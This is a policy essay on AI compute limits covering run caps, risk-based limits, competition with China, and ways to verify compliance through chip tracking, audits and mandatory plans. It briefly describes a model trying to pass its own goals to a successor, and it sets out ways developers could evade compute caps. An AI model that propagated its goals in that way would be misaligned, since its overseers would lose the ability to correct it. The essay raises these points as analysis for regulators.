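In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill's chances have improved but are still poor, because its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, and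 neither majority is large enough to override a veto. According to The Standard, an executive order from President Trump already rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

### Many small runs, better algorithms and spare chips

A cap on single runs depends on what counts as one run. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, save its parameters, and begin a "new" run from them. After ten such runs, it would have a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A law could prevent this by applying the cap to the total compute used throughout a model's history.

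Distillation makes that sum harder to define. Suppose a developer trains ten specialised models, each just under the cap, and uses their answers to train one general model. Counting all the compute used to train the ten teachers would also catch small models that learned only a little from each, while counting a fraction would require someone to choose the fraction. A cap on total research compute avoids this problem because it counts each FLOP once, whichever model benefits. Companies could still try to evade the cap by dividing research among subsidiaries, so the law would have to apply it to the whole corporate group and include rented chips.

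Better algorithms weaken both kinds of cap, just as they weaken a fixed threshold. If efficiency triples each year, then in roughly two years a run at a cap of 10^26 would match today's leading models, which used about 10^27. A run at the bill's cap of 10^25 would match them in about four years if the department left that cap unchanged.

A cap set at the level of today's leading models would slow progress without stopping it. Without a cap, developers gain from larger runs as well as better algorithms. If runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency triples, the combined gain is twelvefold. With run size fixed, only the threefold gain remains, and

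ln 12 / ln 3 ≈ 2.3,

so developers would need about 2.3 years to make one year's worth of progress. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, they would need only 1.8 years. The cap would therefore slow progress least when algorithms were improving fastest, which is also when a government would be most likely to want it.

A cap on total research compute would slow algorithmic progress more than a cap on run size alone, because developers test new algorithms by running experiments. If it reduced the annual efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold while run size also stayed fixed, a year's progress would take about six years. The 1.5-fold figure is an assumption. Researchers with less compute may choose their experiments more carefully and lose little, or they may depend on large trials that they could no longer run.

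Limits also leave companies with chips that they could quickly return to research. Suppose the developer in the example keeps to the 70, 25 and 5% shares for two years while its stock of chips triples annually. It can then perform 9 × 10^28 FLOP a year and uses 4.5 × 10^27 of that for capabilities research. If the limit ended and the developer returned to its old split, its research compute would jump twelvefold to 5.4 × 10^28 FLOP a year. Before the limit, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied all its research chips for two months. After the limit ended, the same run would occupy them for about a week.

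AI Futures Project sees this danger mainly in international agreements, which could last long enough for a lot of unused research capacity to build up. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposed a mechanism called "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the problem. It considers such a mechanism less important for a domestic limit, which would probably not last as long. But two years are enough to produce the jump in the example, and a required customer share makes the jump larger because it keeps chips profitable, so companies keep buying them. A government could reduce the risk by lowering the required shares in steps over many months instead of ending them all at once.

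### Limiting risk instead of compute

Because of problems like these, AI Futures Project would eventually replace compute limits with limits on risk. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that their work is safe enough. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

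The group prefers this for two reasons. First, a limit set at a constant percentage of compute provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas the group wants that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could do more useful safety research. Second, slowing down is often the wrong remedy. If a company catches a model trying to give its successor its own goals, the company should withdraw that model, and a smaller research budget does not make it do so. A limit on risk would reward a company for withdrawing the model, monitoring its systems more closely, or choosing a safer design that costs more to run.

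The proposed limit is very loose by the standards of other industries. In the group's illustration, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and the risk regime reduces this to about 40%. With three leading companies, it says, this works out at roughly 1% a month. If each of the three ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

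1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

Over 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%. A monthly maximum therefore has to fall as development slows, or the extra time adds to the total risk. For comparison, the group cites the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour.

Risk estimates also depend on judgement more than a count of FLOP does. Two competent assessors could easily differ tenfold about the chance of something that has never happened, and companies would press for the lower number. The group accepts this weakness and adds that a hostile government could more easily use risk estimates than a compute limit to punish a company it disliked, because the company would struggle to prove that an assessor was biased. A compute limit applies to every frontier company in the same way, so favouritism is easier to detect.

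This is a good argument for compute limits in the near future. Outsiders can check chips and FLOP more easily than they can check a probability of catastrophe, and finding and training competent risk assessors would take time. The timing problem remains, but a government could reduce it by following the group's suggestion to tighten the required shares as models become more capable.

### Whether foreign rivals would overtake

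The most common objection to any American limit is that Chinese companies would not have to follow it. Critics argue that if those companies carried on at full speed, the United States would lose its lead without becoming any safer, because the most dangerous systems would still be built in China, where it could not regulate them.

AI Futures Project replies that the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead. It puts that lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered, and a halt would leave less to copy. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it, and China might impose its own limits.

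These estimates imply something about slower progress as well as a complete halt. If China needs 12 months to cover a gap of 6 months, it moves at half of current American speed when it has nothing new to copy. Suppose the United States then continued at a quarter of its current speed. China would gain a quarter of a month each month, and catching up would take

6 / (0.5 − 0.25) = 24 months.

The true figure would probably be lower, because American companies would still produce some models and methods for China to copy. The group also based its estimates on judgement rather than measurement. If the lead is really two months, or if Chinese researchers depend less on American work than the group thinks, there is little room for a domestic limit.

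The risk of theft complicates the objection. The group believes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to build more powerful AI, China could steal the models soon after they are finished. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States further ahead in the end. That argument works only if security improves, and a compute limit alone would not improve it.

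The plan to speed up again also has a drawback. Moving chips from serving customers to research would let American companies catch up quickly, but it would cause the same sudden jump in research compute that makes the end of a limit dangerous. The jump would also come under the pressure of a close race, when a government would be least willing to lift the limit in steps.

An international agreement would remove much of this pressure. AI Futures Project thinks one could provide years, perhaps decades, of extra time, compared with at most about a year if the United States acted alone. But an agreement would take longer to negotiate and need stronger checks. On the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on global safety rules. President Trump had told the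 General Assembly a day earlier that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News.

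## Measuring compute and detecting breaches

To enforce a compute threshold, an overseer has to know that a training run exists, who is running it and how large it is. If the law also reserves compute for a stated purpose, the overseer has to know whether the developer used it for that purpose. An overseer can largely determine the size of a run by counting chips, but can learn almost nothing about its purpose that way.

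### How many chips a large run needs

The European Commission writes the chip-based method of counting compute as

C = N × L × H × U

for N chips that run for L seconds and achieve a share U of their top speed H. An H100 that achieves 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is some 29,000 chips for 100 days. With 5,000 chips the run would take 19 months, and with 1,000 nearly eight years.

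If each of the 29,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs about 40 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on this visibility and argues that governments could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. But 40 megawatts is no longer unusual for a data centre. When a landlord in Malaysia ended its contract with a single tenant, Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling, it freed 68.4 megawatts, more than the whole run needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

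A large developer can hide a run even more easily among its own chips. The developer with 800,000 H100s from the earlier example would need less than 4% of them for 100 days, or 1% of its compute for the year. Satellite images would show its data centres but not the run. A 1% error in the developer's yearly compute total would be as large as the run.

Faster chips make a fixed limit harder to enforce. If a new chip delivered 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, 5,800 of them could finish the same run in 100 days. Chips also work faster with shorter number formats. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform the same number of counted operations in roughly half the chip time. An overseer who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would underestimate the run's compute by about half.

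Even with the right top speed, chip-hours give only a range for the total compute used. At 20% to 60% of that speed, 29,000 H100s perform between 0.5 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. To narrow the range, the overseer needs either performance logs or the model's size and the amount of training data, which companies guard more closely than chip-hours.

### What counts toward the total

Chip records and the legal count can also differ when nobody has cheated. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. This can add a second forward pass, which raises the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. The Commission does not require developers to count the repeated work, so a run that legally counts as 10^26 FLOP might use 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP on the chips.

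The rules for synthetic data leave more room for dispute. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. But it need not count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, or to train a teacher model for distillation. The small student model from the earlier example took 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, including the teacher's text generation, but would count as only 6 × 10^23 FLOP if the teacher's text were public. A developer close to the limit might therefore publish its synthetic data to lower its total.

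A developer that merges the parameters of several models must also add up the compute used to train all of them, which makes it harder to build a large model from small runs. Later fine-tuning counts too, but its size is still uncertain when the developer makes its first estimate.

Some exclusions depend on why an operation took place. For example, the Commission leaves out failed experiments in synthetic data generation, so someone has to decide whether an experiment failed or contributed to the model. A limit on total research compute would avoid that question by counting failures too, but someone would still have to separate research from work for customers.

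### Developer reports and cloud records

No single source of evidence answers all of an overseer's questions.

| Evidence | Does a run exist? | Who runs it? | How large is it? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | If declared | Yes | An estimate | A claim |
| Cloud customer records | A strong hint | Whoever signed the contract | A maximum | No |
| Chip registers and location checks | No | The chips' owner, at best | A maximum | No |
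| Auditors inside the company | Yes, on the chips they know of | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Whistleblowers | If someone talks | Yes | Roughly | Often |
| Attestation | On chips that take part | The chips' owner, at best | In principle | In principle |

Developer reports are the easiest evidence to collect, and the EU already uses them. Companies must notify the Commission and keep records of how they estimated their compute, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An investigator can use those records to check the estimate against the chips or the model's architecture. A total in FLOP also reveals little confidential information. However, reports don't cover runs that a developer conceals. Belfield would have companies notify the government before starting a large run, which would at least make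 an unannounced run itself a breach.

Cloud providers know who rents their chips, how many and for how long, and they have less reason than the developer to understate how much compute was used. However, they usually do not know what a customer uses the chips for. The customer may also be a shell company, or may split one run among several providers so that each sees only part of it.

In November 2026, the United States began to rely on such records to enforce its chip export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, and a rule of October 2023 stopped suppliers from exporting the chips to third countries for these companies. But the companies could apparently rent time on the chips lawfully in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce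 Department's export control agency, released an interim rule against this on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from about twenty other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s perform

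750 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

in a year, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The American threshold is a limit on speed, however, and a customer that waited a second year could double its total.

Splitting a run among data centres does not avoid the rule, because BIS adds together "linked" sites that share their work. But each operator has to find out what its customer is doing elsewhere. BIS therefore expects suppliers to obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre does not provide enough information, this is a red flag that the supplier must resolve before it delivers. An overseer of compute limits could likewise hold up the next delivery of chips when records are missing, without having to prove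 that a secret run took place.

These checks reveal customer lists and ownership, but not code or model weights. Their legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. A more basic problem for a domestic compute limit is that the new rule does not require American developers to account for the chips they rent at home.

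### Tracking the chips

With a complete chip register, an overseer would know the most compute each company could use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that records each chip's owners from the factory onwards. Sellers would report every transfer, and inspectors would check the entries against the chips installed in data centres. Malaysia is moving partly in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

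A register omits smuggled chips because smugglers do not file reports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, on illicit shipments of as many as 10,000 chips. If the chips were H100s, one shipment of 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months.

Location checks would help find missing chips. In the version Grunewald describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the chip takes to return a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China. A slow response proves much less, because a busy network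 could also have caused the delay.

The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind on exported chips. The version introduced in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The bill now directs the department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law at that point but is likely to pass into law. It would not require tracking for chips that stay in the United States, where the largest developers are.

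Nvidia once told supporters of chip tracking in Congress that the idea was untested and might be infeasible. On 30 November it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is a small part of the market, though 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or given details of how audits will verify a chip's location.

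Tracking reduces companies' privacy by exposing the size and location of their fleets, and chip buyers may fear that the same software could let a foreign government shut down their chips. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence only monitors chips and cannot disable them. A chip can also be in a permitted location while someone on another continent uses it, which is why BIS needed a separate rule for remote access.

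### Auditors and whistleblowers

The AI Futures Project would give auditors inside a company about the same access as a trusted employee, so they could read the schedule of computing jobs, open the code and question the people who wrote it. They could establish the size of a run from several independent records and usually discover its purpose. They could still miss chips the company had never disclosed, so a chip register and cloud records remain useful.

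This access reveals the most confidential information. An auditor who can check a training run can also learn how to repeat it, and might later work for a competitor. AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for part of the work, because a company can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. The company would have to be sure that the AI auditor had passed on only its findings, and the government would have to be sure that the company had not tampered with the auditor.

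Some companies already give outsiders access to their systems. According to AI Futures Project, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic. Companies grant such access voluntarily, and it is used to assess risks, not to certify that a company has kept to a compute limit. Congress may make some audits mandatory. Lau and colleagues cite a report that a new version of the FRONTIER Act would require audits of AI systems that help to build new models.

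Whistleblowers can reveal a run that nobody was looking for, and can testify that the company hid it on purpose. AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting them might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, provided the penalties for cheating are harsh. Suppose 50 employees know about a secret run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

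1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

If AI systems did most of the work and only 10 people knew about a breach, the chance of someone reporting it would fall to 18%. As companies automate more of their research, governments can rely less on employees to report breaches. A report can also be mistaken or malicious, and few employees know a run's exact size, so investigators would still need the company's records. Those records could contain trade secrets unrelated to the breach.

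In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports. They would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House. It would not reward an employee who reports an oversized training run, because such a run breaks no export rule.

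### Proof from the chips themselves

Attestation might let an overseer learn much of what an auditor would, while revealing fewer of the developer's secrets. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about itself, for example that it is a genuine chip with an approved configuration. An outsider can verify the signature without learning the key. In a more ambitious version, the chip would sign a record of the program it ran. The overseer could then confirm that the chip had only served a finished model, without seeing the model or its users' questions.

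Only the simple version is in wide commercial use in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can attest to their identity and configuration through Fleet Intelligence, but that does not reveal the size of a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips with a built-in limit on FLOP, but concede that mechanisms that alter the hardware are not ready. AI Futures Project thinks auditors are sufficient for domestic rules, but wants governments and companies to fund software proofs as well. It expects that companies would find these proofs hard to defeat without physically tampering with their own data centres. A foreign government could tamper more easily, so an international agreement would need stronger, hardware-based checks.

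Belfield describes a simpler test. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random, and a chip that is busy with something else cannot answer in time. Suppose the developer with 800,000 chips has promised to leave them all idle but is secretly training on 29,000. If the auditor tests 100 chips, the chance of hitting at least one busy chip is

1 − (1 − 29,000/800,000)^100 ≈ 97.5%.

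The auditor learns whether a chip is busy but nothing about the computation, which protects the company's secrets. This makes the test useless when the company is allowed to use its chips for customers, because a busy chip may be doing permitted work. The test would suit a pause much better than a rule about how companies divide their compute.

### Why a total is easier to verify than a use

The number and speed of a developer's chips limit the total compute it can use. Running at top speed for 100 days, 29,000 H100s can perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An overseer who is confident of having found all the chips can therefore rule out a larger run in that time without inspecting any code. The remaining uncertainty is whether the developer has hidden chips, which inspectors know how to look for.

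There is no such ceiling for use. A developer can use a chip to serve customers in the morning and to train a model in the afternoon. Fleet Intelligence records traffic between chips, and heavy traffic may suggest training. But reinforcement learning includes long periods in which a model only generates text, and this computation looks much the same as serving customers. Telling them apart requires records of who requested the text and what happened to it afterwards.

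Mistakes about how compute is used also have larger effects than mistakes about the total. Take the earlier split of 70% for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capabilities research. If auditors miss that a twentieth of the customer share is going to capabilities research, that research gets 8.5% of the company's compute instead of the permitted 5%. If they overestimate the company's total compute by a twentieth, the limit on capabilities research rises only to 5.25% of its actual compute.

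AI Futures Project proposes a publication rule for the safety share that avoids part of this problem, because auditors would not have to judge which experiments are "safety" research. They would go through the complete record of jobs run on the reserved compute and look for each job's published results. A job without published results would be a breach unless the auditors had approved an exception, and they would be told not to approve any that hid progress in capabilities.

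The auditors' work is close to bookkeeping, but it still takes some judgement. They would have to notice if a company published results that were accurate but too vague to use. If a company asked to withhold code, they would also have to judge whether the code contained a capabilities advance. The group considers another arrangement competitive with its own. Under that arrangement, auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company's best models would gain from it. This would keep more of the research secret, but it would bring back the judgement that publication was meant to remove.

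Publication cannot help verify the customer share, because customers' conversations are private. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers exist, that they are independent of the developer, and that none of their data returns to it for training. They could compare the developer's usage logs with its invoices and its customers' payments, as a tax inspector would. A fake customer paying with money from the developer would pass that comparison, so the auditors would also need to know who owns each customer. BIS now expects operators of data centres abroad to ask who owns their customers.

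## Mandatory plans as a form of regulation

An overseer can measure a developer's total compute fairly well but can tell much less about what the developer used it for. In other industries, governments that cannot measure what they care about sometimes require companies to plan for it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named this approach and worked out when it makes sense. Under management-based regulation, a firm must study a problem, choose its own measures against it and write them down. The state decides the plan's purpose and what it must cover.

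### Rules about actions, results and plans

The alternatives to management-based rules are technology standards, which specify what a firm must do, and performance standards, which specify what it must achieve. A technology standard might require every meat plant to install the same refrigeration equipment. A performance standard might limit how many of a plant's meat samples can contain Salmonella. Under the management-based rule that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued in 1996, each plant has to work out where contamination could enter its process, set a limit at each of those points, check that it meets the limits and record the results.

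An AI law could require developers to train models by a particular method, set a test that every model must pass, or make developers work out how their models could cause severe harm and say what they will do about it. A compute limit is closest to the second, a performance standard, because it sets a maximum and lets developers decide how to stay below it.

Management-based laws differ in whether firms must carry out their plans. Meat plants must, and so must American chemical plants, which must plan to prevent accidents under rules that followed the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. It also keeps the plans confidential, so neighbours cannot hold a factory to what it wrote.

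### Testing the argument on frontier AI

The argument for mandatory plans has three premises. First, firms know their own operations better than a regulator does. Second, firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technology suits them all. Third, the results are too hard to measure for the state to set a target instead. If all three hold, the firms should do the planning and the state should check it.

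The first premise fits frontier AI well. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives an example of how detailed rules can go wrong when regulators know less about a technology than the firms they regulate. If regulators ban the use of race as a variable to prevent discrimination, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may stop its developer from finding the problem. But a firm can also use its superior knowledge against the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company has little reason to list a hazard that inspectors would probably miss, especially if it is expensive to fix. A developer that knew how to disguise research as customer service would be unlikely to describe the method in its plan.

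The second premise is only half true. Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules ("guardrails") suit AI badly because its uses vary so much, from cancer detection to film recommendations. They prefer "leashes", flexible requirements under which people in the company monitor the technology. But a compute law would cover only a few companies, which train broadly similar models on similar chips. The stronger reason for flexibility is that the companies' methods change quickly. A plan written when reinforcement learning used little compute would have needed rewriting once it used a fifth of the total.

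Whether the third premise holds depends on what the state wants to limit. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures Salmonella, so plans are a reasonable tool for managing severe risks. Total compute is much easier to measure, so by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a legislature that wants to cap it should set the number itself. Asking developers to propose their own ceilings would leave to them the decision for which the legislature least needs their knowledge. Plans would be more useful for the parts of a limit that are hard to observe, such as how the developer will separate research from work for customers.

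Coglianese and Crum's objection to guardrails does apply to a fixed FLOP limit. But it is a reason to revise the limit regularly, not to let each developer choose one.

The conclusion also assumes that the state can check the plans. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI, watch closely how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both assumptions may be true, since finding faults in a plan is often easier than writing one, but a regulator with very little expertise cannot do either.

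The USDA had inspectors at every meat plant who could see whether staff followed the plant's plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said in 2002 that they might need five more years to review all the plans. A regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps ten plans to read instead of thousands, so it could approve each one in advance, provided it could hire people who understood them. Schuett and colleagues therefore urge governments to build up this capacity urgently.

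### Why a duty to plan is not enough for a compute limit

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when the state must enforce the plan as well as the duty to write one. Let Cp be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs it money. P1 is the penalty the firm expects for having no plan, and P2 the penalty it expects for ignoring the plan it wrote. The firm has three options:

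- write no plan: −P1
- write a plan and ignore it: −Cp − P2
- write a plan and follow it: −Cp + M

If M is positive, a firm that has written a plan will follow it without any threat. The Massachusetts law relies on this. Chemicals cost money, so a factory required to look for ways to use less may find some that pay for themselves.

If M is negative, the firm follows its plan only if P2 is greater than −M, and it prefers writing and following a plan to having none only if P1 is greater than Cp − M. Suppose a plan costs $10 million to write and $1 billion to follow. The firm will do both only if the expected penalty is more than $1 billion for ignoring the plan and more than $1.01 billion for not filing one. A law with a heavy penalty for breaking a plan and a light one for not having a plan would therefore lead firms not to file.

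A compute limit belongs in this second group. The developer in the earlier example spends about $7.5 billion a year on compute for training and research. Under a cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, it could not use two-thirds of that compute, which costs about $5 billion a year. It could rent some of the idle chips to customers, but it would already be doing so if it preferred that to using them for training and research.

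Forcing firms to follow their plans has a side effect. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000, and the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, costs $2 million and becomes compulsory once the regulator learns of it. The expected value is

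0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

so the firm would rather not look. A duty to plan can make it look, but it still has a reason to look carelessly. This is why a regulator that enforces plans also has to review how firms arrived at them.

### Evidence from factories and food plants

Massachusetts credits its planning law with part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. Releases into the environment fell by 87%. But many other New England states without a comparable law also cut their releases faster than the national average, so the Massachusetts figures alone are weak evidence of what planning achieved.

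Fourteen states adopted mandatory planning for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) made a better comparison, between changes at plants that had to plan and changes at plants that did not, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. The plants that had to plan reduced their total releases, measured in pounds, by more than the others did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

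Bennear's study is good evidence that a planning duty can change what firms do. But states chose whether to adopt the laws, and those that did may have been pressing their factories in other ways too. The study's total in pounds also counts a pound of a very poisonous chemical the same as a pound of a mild one. The larger problem in applying the study to a compute limit is that the factories could often save money by following their plans, and a developer under a compute limit could not.

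Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a wider group of state pollution-prevention programmes, using 16 years of data on nearly 6,500 plants. They estimate that the programmes reduced a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. Most of these programmes offered technical advice, seminars, grants or awards, so the study does not repeat Bennear's test of mandatory planning. Some states also charged filing fees and penalised plants for failing to report. Plants responded to these fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If developers behaved the same way, penalties in a compute plan would affect how much compute they used more than what they used it for.

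It is unclear how often mandatory plans changed only paperwork. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of Massachusetts facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. The remaining fifth or so had produced a plan but reported no project. Some of them may have treated planning as a formality, while others may have made an honest effort and found nothing worth doing.

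The food industry is a more worrying case. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete, so the plan was deficient before anyone tried to follow it. Yet after the rules took effect, Salmonella became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the type of meat. Even poor plans may have made plants more careful, or the decline may be due to the Salmonella limits that the department introduced alongside the plans.

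Inspection can turn into a review of paperwork, as it often did at fish processors. The Food and Drug Administration visited each processor once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the inspections that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the records. A compute auditor who saw only the developer's weekly totals would also be reading records without observing the activity they describe.

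### AI plans without a backstop

AI companies have already written plans that no law required them to follow. In 2024, a group of leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. The commitments gave no public body the power to reject a weak framework, and a company that published nothing faced embarrassment at most.

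Four months after the deadline, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that the industry had still not settled on norms for transparency and remained opaque in important areas. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to a clear standard and outsiders can check their safety claims. Their finding covers transparency in general, so it does not show how well any one company kept its Seoul promise.

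In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge from its safety policy to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. It didn't need anyone outside the company to agree, which is normal for a voluntary policy but would be a serious gap in a mandatory one. A law could let a developer propose changes at any time but keep the old plan in force until the regulator accepted the new one.

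In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump at the White House. The accord is voluntary, and its main measures include safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). External audits would be better than relying on a company's own word. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that when a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the regulator then has to watch both the company and the auditor.

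These cases cannot show that only compulsion works, because all of the companies chose to take part and there is no comparable group that had to. Compulsion might even have produced weaker promises, since Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to pledge to pause if a court could have enforced the pledge.

Voluntary targets sometimes coincide with large improvements. In a programme that Bui and Kapon describe, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited more than 5,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies exceeded the targets by 1994. However, the Clean Air Act already regulated all 17 chemicals, and researchers still disagree about whether the voluntary programme made any difference.

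The AI cases show that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Developers could quickly abandon a voluntary limit on compute, because each would lose research by complying and would fear that its rivals were not complying. The argument for compulsion rests mainly on that incentive, and three recent episodes add only a little support.

### What a checkable plan contains

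The Massachusetts rules require firms to make "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. An inspector can hardly prove that a firm has not made this effort. A meat plant's plan must be far more exact. It must specify the limits, how often staff will check them, and what staff will do if a reading is too high.

A compute plan could follow the same pattern. The table shows how a developer with a cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year for training and research might write its four most important parts.

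| Part of the plan | Too vague to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | "We will use compute responsibly." | At most 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028, counting failed runs and synthetic data |
| Dated steps | "We will improve our records." | A purpose label on every computing job by 1 January; totals to the auditor every week from then on |
| Named responsibility | "Our teams take this seriously." | The head of computing signs each weekly total, and the chief executive signs the annual one |
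| Response to a miss | "We will take appropriate action." | At 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, no new run above 10^25 without the auditor's consent; at 2 × 10^27, all training and research stop |

The target has to define what counts toward it, or the developer and the auditor could both report honestly and still disagree. The weekly totals let the auditor see early whether the developer is likely to exceed the cap. With a cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP for the year, a developer working at a steady pace would use 10^27 by the end of June. If it had used 1.2 × 10^27 by then and continued at that rate, it would reach the cap at the end of October, so the auditor would have four months to ask about it.

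A signature gives investigators a person to question and makes it harder for a company to blame a breach on confusion between departments, though the signed total may still be false. It also provides the human oversight that Coglianese and Crum call for, so the person who signs needs the authority to stop a computing job.

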